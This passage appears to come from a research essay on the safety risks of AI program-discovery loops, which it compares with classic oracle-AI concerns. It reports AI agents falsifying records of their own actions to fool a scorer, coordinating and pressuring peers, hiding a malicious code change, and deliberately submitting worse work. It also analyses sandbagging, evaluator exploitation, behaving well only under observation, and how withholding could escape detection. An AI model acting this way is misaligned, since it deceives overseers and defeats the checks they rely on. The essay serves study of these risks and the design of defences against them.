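An oracle that spreads a hidden message over several answers needs an aim that extends beyond the current answer, a later reader who can decode the message, and a channel that preserves it. The channel usually has enough capacity. For example, if a program has five variable names and each could be any of a thousand natural-sounding words, the choice of names can carry about 50 bits without changing what the program does. The lasting aim is the most important requirement, because an oracle whose only aim is its current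 answer gains nothing from a message that takes effect later.

A message from a single-call generator would have to survive selection in the program database, while a persistent agent can write to its own memory or to a shared archive.

One check proposed in 2012 has operators compare the answers of several oracles, and coordination between copies would undermine it. To coordinate, the copies must know about one another, be able to communicate or guess what the others will do, and have a reason to help. The last condition matters most, because two copies that pursue only their own scores may trade favours, but neither has a reason to ruin its own score for the other.

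Some of the agents in the July incident ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn about the scorer. Several noted that they would never see the results. Other agents recruited them, sometimes with considerable pressure. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated to end its run for the group, but agreed after others urged it to, reasoning that its own chances might already be close to zero.

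Many of the volunteers had little to lose, so their sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Still, METR saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool and believes this habit carried over to improvised channels. So agents with a general habit of helping their peers can coordinate on a large scale without a secret long-term plan.

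This raises doubts about the episodic reward that Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on. OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the internal model, so outsiders can't tell whether each agent's reward depended only on its own task. If it did, rewarding each agent separately did not make the agents care only about their own results. The same doubt applies to retrained generators, because an episodic reward doesn't prove that the trained model is indifferent to what happens after the episode.

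The agents also tried to conceal what they had done, mostly from the automatic scorer. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the records contained small falsified passages. In every case METR saw, the agents said they were tampering to trick the scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed reached the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. METR also describes an agent that wrote an innocuous description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and a human reviewer could have read that description.

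### Behaving well only under observation

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also considered an oracle that gives good answers while people are checking it and waits for a better opportunity to pursue its own aim. Such an oracle needs an aim that its keepers would correct if they knew about it, and the aim has to last until the opportunity comes. The strategy also depends on the oracle being aware enough of its situation to recognise when it is being checked.

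An oracle may need to be quite sure that no one is watching before it misbehaves. If it would gain 1 point by misbehaving unobserved and lose 9 by being caught, misbehaving has a positive expected payoff only when the chance that someone is watching is below 10 per cent. An oracle that can't tell tests from real use has to behave as if every question might be a test.

Current models can often tell tests from ordinary use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of models being tested and 333 of models in ordinary use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally, and used the answers to score how much the record looked like a test. They report the chance that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, which would be 0.5 if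 the models were guessing. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each commercial family the newest model did best.

Those figures don't show how often a model is confident enough to act on its judgement. They also measure only what a model can do when prompted, so they don't show whether it would think about tests on its own. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an alignment test in which Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts, although a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

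Some of the apparent skill may also come from recognising a writing style. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the variation in scores for ordinary conversations came from which model had written them. Every model that judged the conversations rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. Li and colleagues adjusted the main results to reduce this effect.

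Testers can make an artificial setting more realistic, but they may not be able to disguise the task itself. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many dangerous tasks are ones that models probably don't yet perform in real use. A model with this information can treat such a task as evidence that it is being tested.

In a discovery loop, the generator hardly needs to guess when its output will go unobserved. AlphaEvolve's prompt describes the evaluator, which is supposed to score every candidate, and the unobserved period comes later, when people use the winning program for real work. A generator could write a program that behaves properly on inputs like the evaluator's and differently on others. Even a frozen single-call generator could do this if it had that aim, because the program would carry out the plan. Retraining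 on the evaluator's scores would not discourage it, since those scores never cover later use. The best protections are to test the program on inputs not used in the search, as Google did with its scheduling rule, and to read the code.

### Holding back good candidates

A generator might also be able to write a good program but deliberately withhold it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. In a discovery loop, the evaluator scores only the programs it receives, so sandbagging would look like an ordinary failure to find anything better.

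Withholding is a risk only if the generator has a preference that competes with the score. A generator that pursued only a high score would submit its best program every time. The Claude Mythos model that deliberately submitted a worse solution to avoid suspicion evidently had some aim besides a high score.

Withholding is difficult for a single-call generator because its samples are separate. Suppose an honest generator would write a record-breaking program once in 1,000 samples, or about 1,000 times in a million. If a generator withheld 99 per cent of these programs, about ten would still get through, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 22,000. To have an even chance of withholding them all, it could let through only about one in 1,400. Withholding fails if even one program gets through, because the database keeps it and the loop builds on it.

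In a smaller loop of 5,000 samples, an honest generator would write about five record-breaking programs. If a generator withheld 99 per cent of such programs, there would be a 95 per cent chance that none got through. AlphaEvolve's runs are closer to this size, so consistent withholding would be easier to hide there.

Retraining makes it harder for a model to keep withholding good programs if it occasionally produces one, because training then makes similar programs more likely. If the model never produces a good program, training has nothing to reinforce.

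A persistent agent can withhold a good result much more easily. An agent like those in AgenticEvolve could use its own test scripts to find an excellent program, then submit the second best. This would take only one decision. Someone who read the scripts might notice, but the evaluator's score would not reveal it.

Outside testers have struggled to detect sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. Another team could not reliably identify those models, even with access to their internal workings. Training the models on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back.

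Nobody has a correct demonstration of a record that hasn't been reached yet. Researchers could demonstrate the solution to a solved problem of the same kind, but a model might stop withholding on that problem and keep withholding on the open one.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies to language models a test that psychologists use to detect people faking poor memory. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a two-choice test should get about half of them right by guessing, so a score well below half suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. When told to underperform, the small models in that study mostly favoured answers in certain positions instead of avoiding the correct ones. The test is also hard to apply to a discovery loop, because there is no score that an honest but ignorant generator should get. For example, a cap set of 496 lists in eight dimensions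 could come from a generator that is withholding one of 512 or from a generator that has never found one that large.

### The three designs compared

Whether a model has the preferences these risks require depends mostly on its training. The table therefore shows what each design would let a model with those preferences do.

| Risk and the assumption that does the work | Frozen single-call generator | Retrained generator | Persistent agent |
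|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading its keepers (a preference for release) | Unlikely. People read few of its programs, and it can't respond to doubts. | Unlikely, but training can teach persuasion if a language model gives the scores. | Possible. It can write to people or other models and adapt to their replies. |
| Slanting answers (a preference about what readers do) | Limited, because the evaluator measures the program. Ties leave it some choice. | Limited. Training discourages slants that lower the score and ignores ties. | Possible, especially in summaries and explanations that nobody scores. |
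| Seeking resources (persistence, with a channel that brings something back) | No. Its answer is complete before anything could come back. | No, though training may favour programs that take extra computing time. | Yes. Agents did this in July 2026. |
| Hiding messages across answers (an aim that outlasts the answer) | Possible through the program database, but selection removes most messages. | Possible by the same route, but a benefit to later programs earns it no reward. | Possible. Its memory and any shared archive keep what it writes. |
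| Behaving well only when checked (recognising a check) | Possible, by writing a program that behaves differently in real use. | Possible in the same way, since the scores don't cover later use. | Possible, both in its programs and in its own conduct. |
| Coordinating with copies (a reason to help them) | Weak. The copies are identical but communicate only through stored programs. | Weaker where training compares samples with one another, which makes them rivals. | Yes. About 1,200 agents did so in July 2026. |
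| Withholding good candidates (a preference that competes with the score) | Hard over a million samples and easier over a few thousand. | Harder, because training reinforces any good program that slips through. | Easy. It can test programs privately and submit a worse one. |

### Whether a single call could be enough

A sceptic could object that the table underestimates what one call can contain. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. In that reasoning, a capable enough generator could infer who will read its program, decide whether it is being tested and compare several possible answers. On this view, such a generator would be equivalent to the 2012 oracle, which was reset after every answer but would have been just as dangerous choosing each answer separately.

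The objection is right about much of this. The weights can hold a preference from earlier training, and a prompt can contain plenty of information about the situation. The *EvalDetectBench* results came from models given only a transcript and a question. So the single-call design doesn't rule out a slanted choice among tied programs, a program that misbehaves later, or withholding. Ruling these out requires evidence about the particular model.

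The objection is weaker for plans that depend on finding things out. Feedback helps an intruder just as it helps a discovery loop. If a break-in takes five steps and each guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, the intruder needs about 50 attempts with feedback on each step and about 100,000 without it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had feedback, and they also learned from one another's failures.

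Greater capability narrows this gap. If the chance of getting each step right rises to 9 in 10, a single attempt succeeds 59 per cent of the time. No current evidence suggests that a model can plan an intrusion into an unfamiliar system that reliably without testing any of the steps, but being limited to a single call does not make it impossible.

The generator can also write a program that makes repeated attempts in its place, much as AlphaEvolve's evolved programs run their own searches. With network access, such a program could explore its surroundings after the generator had finished, so it would have the persistence and the channel that a single call to the generator lacks. FunSearch's time and memory limits leave little room for this, but AlphaEvolve allows each candidate far more computing. The evaluator, where the programs run, therefore needs the physical isolation that Armstrong,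 Sandberg and Bostrom recommended for the oracle, even if the generator has no tools.

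## Oracle risks that arise without an agent

Even with a well-isolated evaluator and a generator that has no goals, a discovery loop can produce harmful results. Its selection rule favours any effect that raises a program's recorded score, whether or not anyone intended it. Effects that occur after the last score the loop uses don't influence which programs survive. Suppose two scheduling rules do equally well in a simulator, but one would wear out real disks twice as fast. If the simulator doesn't model disk wear, the loop is as likely to keep the harmful rule as the harmless one.

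A program can score well by exploiting a flaw in its evaluator, and a forecast can score well by influencing the event it predicts, if people read it beforehand. Other harms appear only when people use the result, and the search does not select for or against them.

### High scores from a faulty evaluator

Evaluator exploitation means getting a high score through a flaw in the evaluator rather than by solving the intended problem. A clear example in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* involves networks of points joined by edges. A network with many edges must contain some triangles, and mathematicians know the smallest possible share of triangles for each share of edges. These minimums form a curve when plotted. To test whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover this curve, the researchers asked it for 100 networks, plotted each one as a point and joined neighbouring points with straight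 lines. A smaller area under the lines meant a better score.

AlphaEvolve soon reached an area smaller than the area under the true curve, which should have been impossible. Parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on such a part runs below the curve. The curve √x also bulges upwards. The area under it from x = 0 to x = 1 is 2/3, but the area under the straight line between its ends is 1/2. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible.

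It is hard to call the generator's behavior cheating. The researchers had asked only for 100 lists of numbers, without naming the problem, to make the task harder, so the generator had little information for distinguishing a real solution from a false one. The loop kept whichever programs made the area smaller, regardless of whether the generator could make that distinction.

Georgiev and colleagues then changed the score, using a known limit on how steeply the true curve can rise. From each point they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line with slope 3 to the right, and they measured the area below all of these lines. The region under the true curve always lies inside that area, so the new score can understate how good a candidate is but never overstate it. The search then converged on the correct curve. They had noticed the flaw in the original score because they already knew the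 correct curve, but on an open problem the flawed result would have looked like a discovery.

Other loopholes produced false scores too. Some problems require a function that is never negative, but a computer can check its value at only a limited number of points. For example, cos(2πx) equals 1 at every whole number and −1 halfway between them, so it would pass a test that checked only whole numbers. Other false scores came from evaluators that relied on answers from cheap language models.

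For two geometry problems, the researchers closed likely loopholes in advance. The first was to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. A program could nearly achieve this by squeezing some corners together, so they divided the error by the square of the shortest side. In the second problem, about touching cylinders, a program could exploit rounding errors by making cylinders nearly parallel, so the evaluator accepted contacts only inside a cube 100 units wide.

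The Japanese company Sakana AI discovered a flaw of this kind only after announcing its results. In February 2025 it presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster programs for Nvidia's graphics processors. Sakana claimed that its programs ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users tested some of them and found that one with a very large claimed speed-up was slower than the standard version. The company acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. Speed is an especially risky score without this check, because a program can be extremely fast if it doesn't have to give the right answer.

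### Adding a reviewer to the loop

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a system, Vesper, that checks for such programs during the search. Persistent agents write the programs. After the evaluator scores a program, another language model agent reads the code and rejects it if it seems to exploit the evaluator.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, where the score is the sum of the radii. Without the reviewer, some programs scored above 10 billion. No real packing can score above 2.88, because the circles' total area is at most 1. The squares of their radii therefore add up to at most 1/π, which limits the sum of the 26 radii to √(26/π). A simple limit can remove the absurd scores, and the researchers excluded everything above 3 when they reported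 runs without the reviewer. A false score of 2.637 would be harder to catch, because it would look like a new record.

The reviewer rejected 16.6 per cent of GPT-5.2-Codex's programs when the agents could look up earlier attempts and 7.8 per cent when they could not. It rejected none of the programs by the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models exploit evaluators more often. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because they compared only two models on one task, with two runs for each version of the system. The reviewer was also GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, so the weaker model was judging its own programs and may have missed exploits in them.

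The reviewer didn't clearly improve the search either. With GPT-5.2-Codex and no access to earlier attempts, the best valid score was 2.63599 with or without the reviewer. With access to them, it was 2.63110 with the reviewer and 2.63599 without. The false scores evidently did not stop the loop from developing sound programs, perhaps because Vesper draws 30 per cent of its parent programs from the lower-scoring 80 per cent.

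FunSearch's selection rule would offer much less protection. A program with an enormous false score would appear in nearly every prompt on its island. That island would survive every four-hourly reset, and each wiped island would have a one-in-five chance of restarting from the false program. The number of affected islands would therefore double on average at each reset until they outnumbered the others. One such program could spread to all ten islands in about a day.

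This can happen even when exploits are rare, because a search long enough to find rare good ideas also finds rare mistakes in the evaluator. If one sample in 100,000 exploits a flaw, a search with a thousand samples has about a 1 per cent chance of finding an exploit, while a search with a million samples will find ten on average.

Beck and colleagues had to strengthen their evaluators for this reason. After noticing false scores on the problem about sums and differences of sets, they added checks that the numbers in a set are whole, distinct and small enough for the computer's arithmetic to handle. The evaluator's code appears in the prompt, so the generator has access to these rules.

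Even a sensible tolerance for rounding errors can matter when records are very close. The usual circle-packing check lets two circles overlap by a ten-billionth of the square's width. If each of the 26 radii grew by half that amount, the score would rise by 1.3 billionths. Beck and colleagues examined two record claims that other groups published online, and neither passed their check without the tolerance. After they shrank the circles slightly, one claim fell below their own best score and the other exceeded it by about a quadrillionth. They point out that at this precision, the order of a computer's calculations can decide whether a packing is valid.

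### Predictions that help make themselves true

Even a flawless evaluator can reward an unwanted effect if people see an answer before it is scored. A self-confirming prediction, for example, comes true, or closer to true, because someone published it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the oracle's forecast, each company makes a fixed base profit. If the oracle publishes a forecast, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes

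0.7 × base profit + 0.6 × forecast.

For a company with a base profit of 6, a forecast of 6 leads to an actual profit of 7.8. Suppose the forecaster then uses the latest profit as its next forecast, while the base profit stays the same. A forecast of 7.8 leads to a profit of 8.88, and a forecast of 8.88 leads to about 9.53. Each new forecast closes 40 per cent of the remaining gap to 10.5. A forecast of 10.5 would be exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

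No one in this example is aiming for a profit of 10.5. The forecaster only corrects its errors, and the readers only respond to the forecast. The settling point, or fixed point, comes from the strength of their response. If the 0.6 were 1.2, a forecast of 6 would lead to a profit of 11.4, a forecast of 11.4 would lead to a profit of 17.88, and the forecasts and profits would keep growing.

Some situations have more than one fixed point. For example, a bank's customers might read a forecast of how many of them will withdraw their money this week. About 10 per cent withdraw if the forecast is below half, and about 90 per cent do if it is above half. Forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent are both accurate, and a forecaster that only corrects its errors will reach whichever is on the same side of half as its first forecast.

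Selecting forecasters for accuracy can be worse than simple correction, because it may favour the more harmful fixed point. Suppose withdrawals typically differ from the forecast by 5 percentage points in a calm week but by only 1 point in a panic. The average squared error is then 25 for forecasters that predict calm and 1 for those that predict panic. Keeping the most accurate forecasters therefore means keeping those that cause panics.

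In *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), Rubi and Johannes raise this worry about oracles in general. An oracle scored on accuracy has an incentive to give forecasts that make the world more predictable, and the most predictable worlds may be terrible for people. They mostly discuss an oracle that takes its own influence into account, but selection can favour the same forecasts even if nothing in the system understands that influence.

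### Learning only from hidden forecasts

The erasure design avoids this feedback by rewarding only forecasts that nobody reads. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested it on their companies with a neural network that had one hidden layer of 128 units. The network learned only from episodes in which an erasure hid its forecast, and its error in those episodes fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts stayed above zero because it kept predicting the base profit, while the actual profit was 30 per cent higher.

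The design trades accuracy for safety. The base profits run from 0 to 25, so if the oracle gets equally many questions about each company, the remaining average squared error on its published forecasts is about 19.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the counterfactual oracle as a form of supervised learning, in which a model learns from correct answers that its own output did not influence. People may still see the question while they work out the correct answer. Wei Dai treats self-confirming predictions as a form of reward hacking, and at first he thought that this training method eliminated both. He later revised that view. The researcher Alex Turner had objected in the comments that a physical machine calculates the error, and a capable system might tamper with that machine. Unlike the feedback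 between forecasts and profits, this risk requires a system that looks for ways to tamper.

Training on old records seems easier and ensures that a new forecaster can't have influenced the events it learns from, but Rubi and Johannes point out that those records don't determine how it will behave later. One model might predict what will happen after people read its forecast, while another predicts what would happen without the forecast. Both fit the old records equally well, because no forecast affected the events in them. In the company example, the first model would answer 10.5 and the second would answer 6.

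The feedback can also return when several oracles are trained with erasures. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies that each ask their own oracle for the price of semiconductors. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. Under the profit rule with a base of 6, each oracle's best answer is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast. Both answers satisfy this rule only at 10.5, the fixed point that the erasures were meant to avoid. Erasing both forecasts together would avoid this, but the companies would have to coordinate.

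Operators who want to read every answer have to choose their questions carefully. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions for which publishing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. Suppose an oracle has to name the more profitable of two companies, which would make profits of 10 and 9 if neither were named. If being named adds 0.5 to a company's profit, naming the second raises its profit only to 9.5, so the first is still the right answer. If being named adds 2, naming the second raises its profit to 11, so the oracle's answer determines which company is more profitable.

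### When an outer loop rewards later effects

Selection over a long period can reward effects that no single score measures. A commenter on Wei Dai's post imagined a training method that leaves a model unchanged when it succeeds at a task and randomises all its weights when it fails. Each success or failure depends only on the current task. But a model survives only if it keeps succeeding, so the method favours models whose answers make later tasks easier.

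For example, suppose one model has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each task. Another has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at its first task, but its answers make the later tasks easier, so it has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at each of those. The first model has about a 0.5 per cent chance of surviving 50 tasks, while the second has about a 49 per cent chance. The commenter later accepted that the argument does not apply to gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which adjusts weights to reduce the current error. He still thought it applied to evolutionary algorithms.

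David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike observed a similar effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They built a simple test in which one action lowers a learner's immediate reward but puts it in a better position at the next step. Training rewarded only the immediate result, so the learner should have ignored the later benefit. When the researchers added population-based training, an outer loop that regularly replaces the worse learners with copies of the better ones, learners often started to take this action. The outer loop compared results over longer periods, so it favoured learners that had improved their own circumstances. As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had made.

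Selection among models can't happen when there is only a single frozen generator. But it would happen if a company ran many discovery loops with different models and kept the models whose loops did best over several months. Those models might have done better partly because their earlier results had made the later problems easier.

### Why the kind of evaluator matters

The size of a cap set depends only on the lists in it. Publishing the set, praising it or betting on it cannot add another list, so a correct evaluator for this problem leaves no room for a self-confirming answer. Other evaluators leave more:

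| What provides the score | When the score is settled | Whether readers' reactions can change it |
|---|---|---|
| A program that checks a cap set | As soon as the candidate has run | No |
| A simulator that uses recorded workloads | As soon as the simulation ends | No, but workloads recorded later may reflect a rule already in use |
| People who rate an answer | After they have read it | Yes, because the answer can influence their judgement |
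| A share price next week | After traders have seen the forecast | Yes, because traders act on the forecast |

Google used a simulator to test AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule on workloads that the rule could not have influenced. But now that the rule is in use, Google's teams may learn which jobs it places quickly and adjust their requests to suit it. If Google later used the new workloads to evaluate replacement rules, those workloads would partly reflect the current rule's influence, and similar rules might do better than they would have on the old workloads.

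Mathematics sometimes relies on human judgement. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* says that a mathematical discovery made with AI needs either a proof that a computer can check without human involvement or an expert to certify it. An elegant but faulty proof could mislead the expert. However, the expert's approval doesn't make the theorem true, so another mathematician can find the mistake later. A share price forecast that causes the rise it predicts contains no such mistake, because the price did rise.

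### Solutions with harmful side effects

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argued that a powerful search can return a dangerous plan even if it has no goals of its own, because the plan may meet people's criteria for a solution in a way they would never have accepted. He also warned of a separate risk, that a sufficiently sophisticated search might have to manage its own work so intelligently that it began to resemble an agent.

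One of his examples is an electronic circuit that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002. They used an evolutionary algorithm to connect transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits instead got its signal by working as a radio. It used tracks on its circuit board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. The evaluator measured only the circuit's output, so it couldn't distinguish a radio from an oscillator.

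The circuit was harmless, although it would have stopped working away from the computers. It shows that a search can use parts of its surroundings that its designers never considered part of the problem. FunSearch's programs have far fewer ways to do this, since each one runs under strict limits and returns a collection of lists.

The risk is greater when the solution is a plan for the real world and harmful shortcuts make the target easier to reach. Suppose a search considers a million plans, of which 1,000 would cause serious harm that the score does not measure. Suppose also that one in ten of the harmful plans reaches the target, compared with one in 100,000 of the safe plans. The search will then find about 100 harmful plans and ten safe plans that reach the target. Harmful plans therefore make up about 91 per cent of the successful plans, although they are 0.1 per cent of all the plans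 considered.

Selection alone is unlikely to assemble an elaborate scheme that starts only after the search, because it doesn't favor parts that don't raise the score. But a discovered program can still cause harm by accident in later use. For example, a scheduling rule may wear out disks because of a flaw that nobody thought to test for.

### When the winning program is itself an agent

A discovery loop can also search for programs that act. Georgiev and colleagues let AlphaEvolve write code that could call language models, and tried this on logic puzzles and a guessing game. The same method could search for programs that control robots, trade shares or manage other software. The frozen generator would then only write the agent's code, and it could stop running once the search ended.

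Selection would influence the agent's goals by keeping whatever made it act in ways that scored well in tests. But different goals can lead to the same actions in those tests. Suppose a loop evolves a controller for delivery robots in a simulated warehouse where the charging station is always next to the loading bay. A controller that heads for the charger will score as well as one that heads for the bay. In a real warehouse where the two are far apart, the controller that heads for the charger will take its deliveries to the wrong place.

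This is a version of the mesa-optimization that Hubinger and colleagues describe, but the optimizer is in the winning program instead of the generator's weights. It also resembles the case where developers breed candidate oracles, except that here the loop returns the agent as its answer.

Testing in simulated warehouses with the charger in different places would help, because the controllers that headed for it would lose points. Reading the code would also help if it contained the whole method. If the program called a language model to make its decisions, part of its behaviour would depend on that model's weights, which people can't read the way they can read code.

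### Misuse, dangerous knowledge and races

Misuse is one risk that requires neither an agent nor a mistake in selection, because a person provides the harmful goal. A discovery loop searches for whatever scores well on its evaluator, and someone could write an evaluator that measures how well a program avoids antivirus software.

Developers train many language models to refuse harmful requests, but that training works only if the model can recognise the purpose of a request. AlphaEvolve's prompts describe the task, so its generator has a chance to detect a harmful purpose. With FunSearch, a malicious user could give the function a harmless name and keep the real purpose in the scoring code, which the generator never receives. The company that runs the loop would have to inspect the scoring code or control who may use the system.

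Correct answers to innocent questions can also be dangerous. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on how hard it is to find the prime factors of very large numbers. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, so the problem has an ideal evaluator. Users might run a loop on it only to solve a famous problem, but if the loop found a fast method, anyone who learned that method could break the encryption. Confining the machine would not help once the users had published the result.

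Keeping the method secret might not be enough either. News that a fast factoring method existed could help other groups by showing them the search was worth the effort, much as the hint about better Nikodym sets helped AlphaEvolve. The discoverers would need to warn the people who maintain encryption systems, but each person they told would make the secret harder to keep.

Competition between owners makes all of these problems worse. Building careful evaluators, testing on new data and reviewing the winning code all take time. Suppose two companies each need a month to check a new trading program, and the first to use it will earn most of the profit. Each has a reason to skip the check, even if both would prefer that neither did. Competition also gives them a reason to run longer searches, which are more likely to find any flaw in an untested evaluator.
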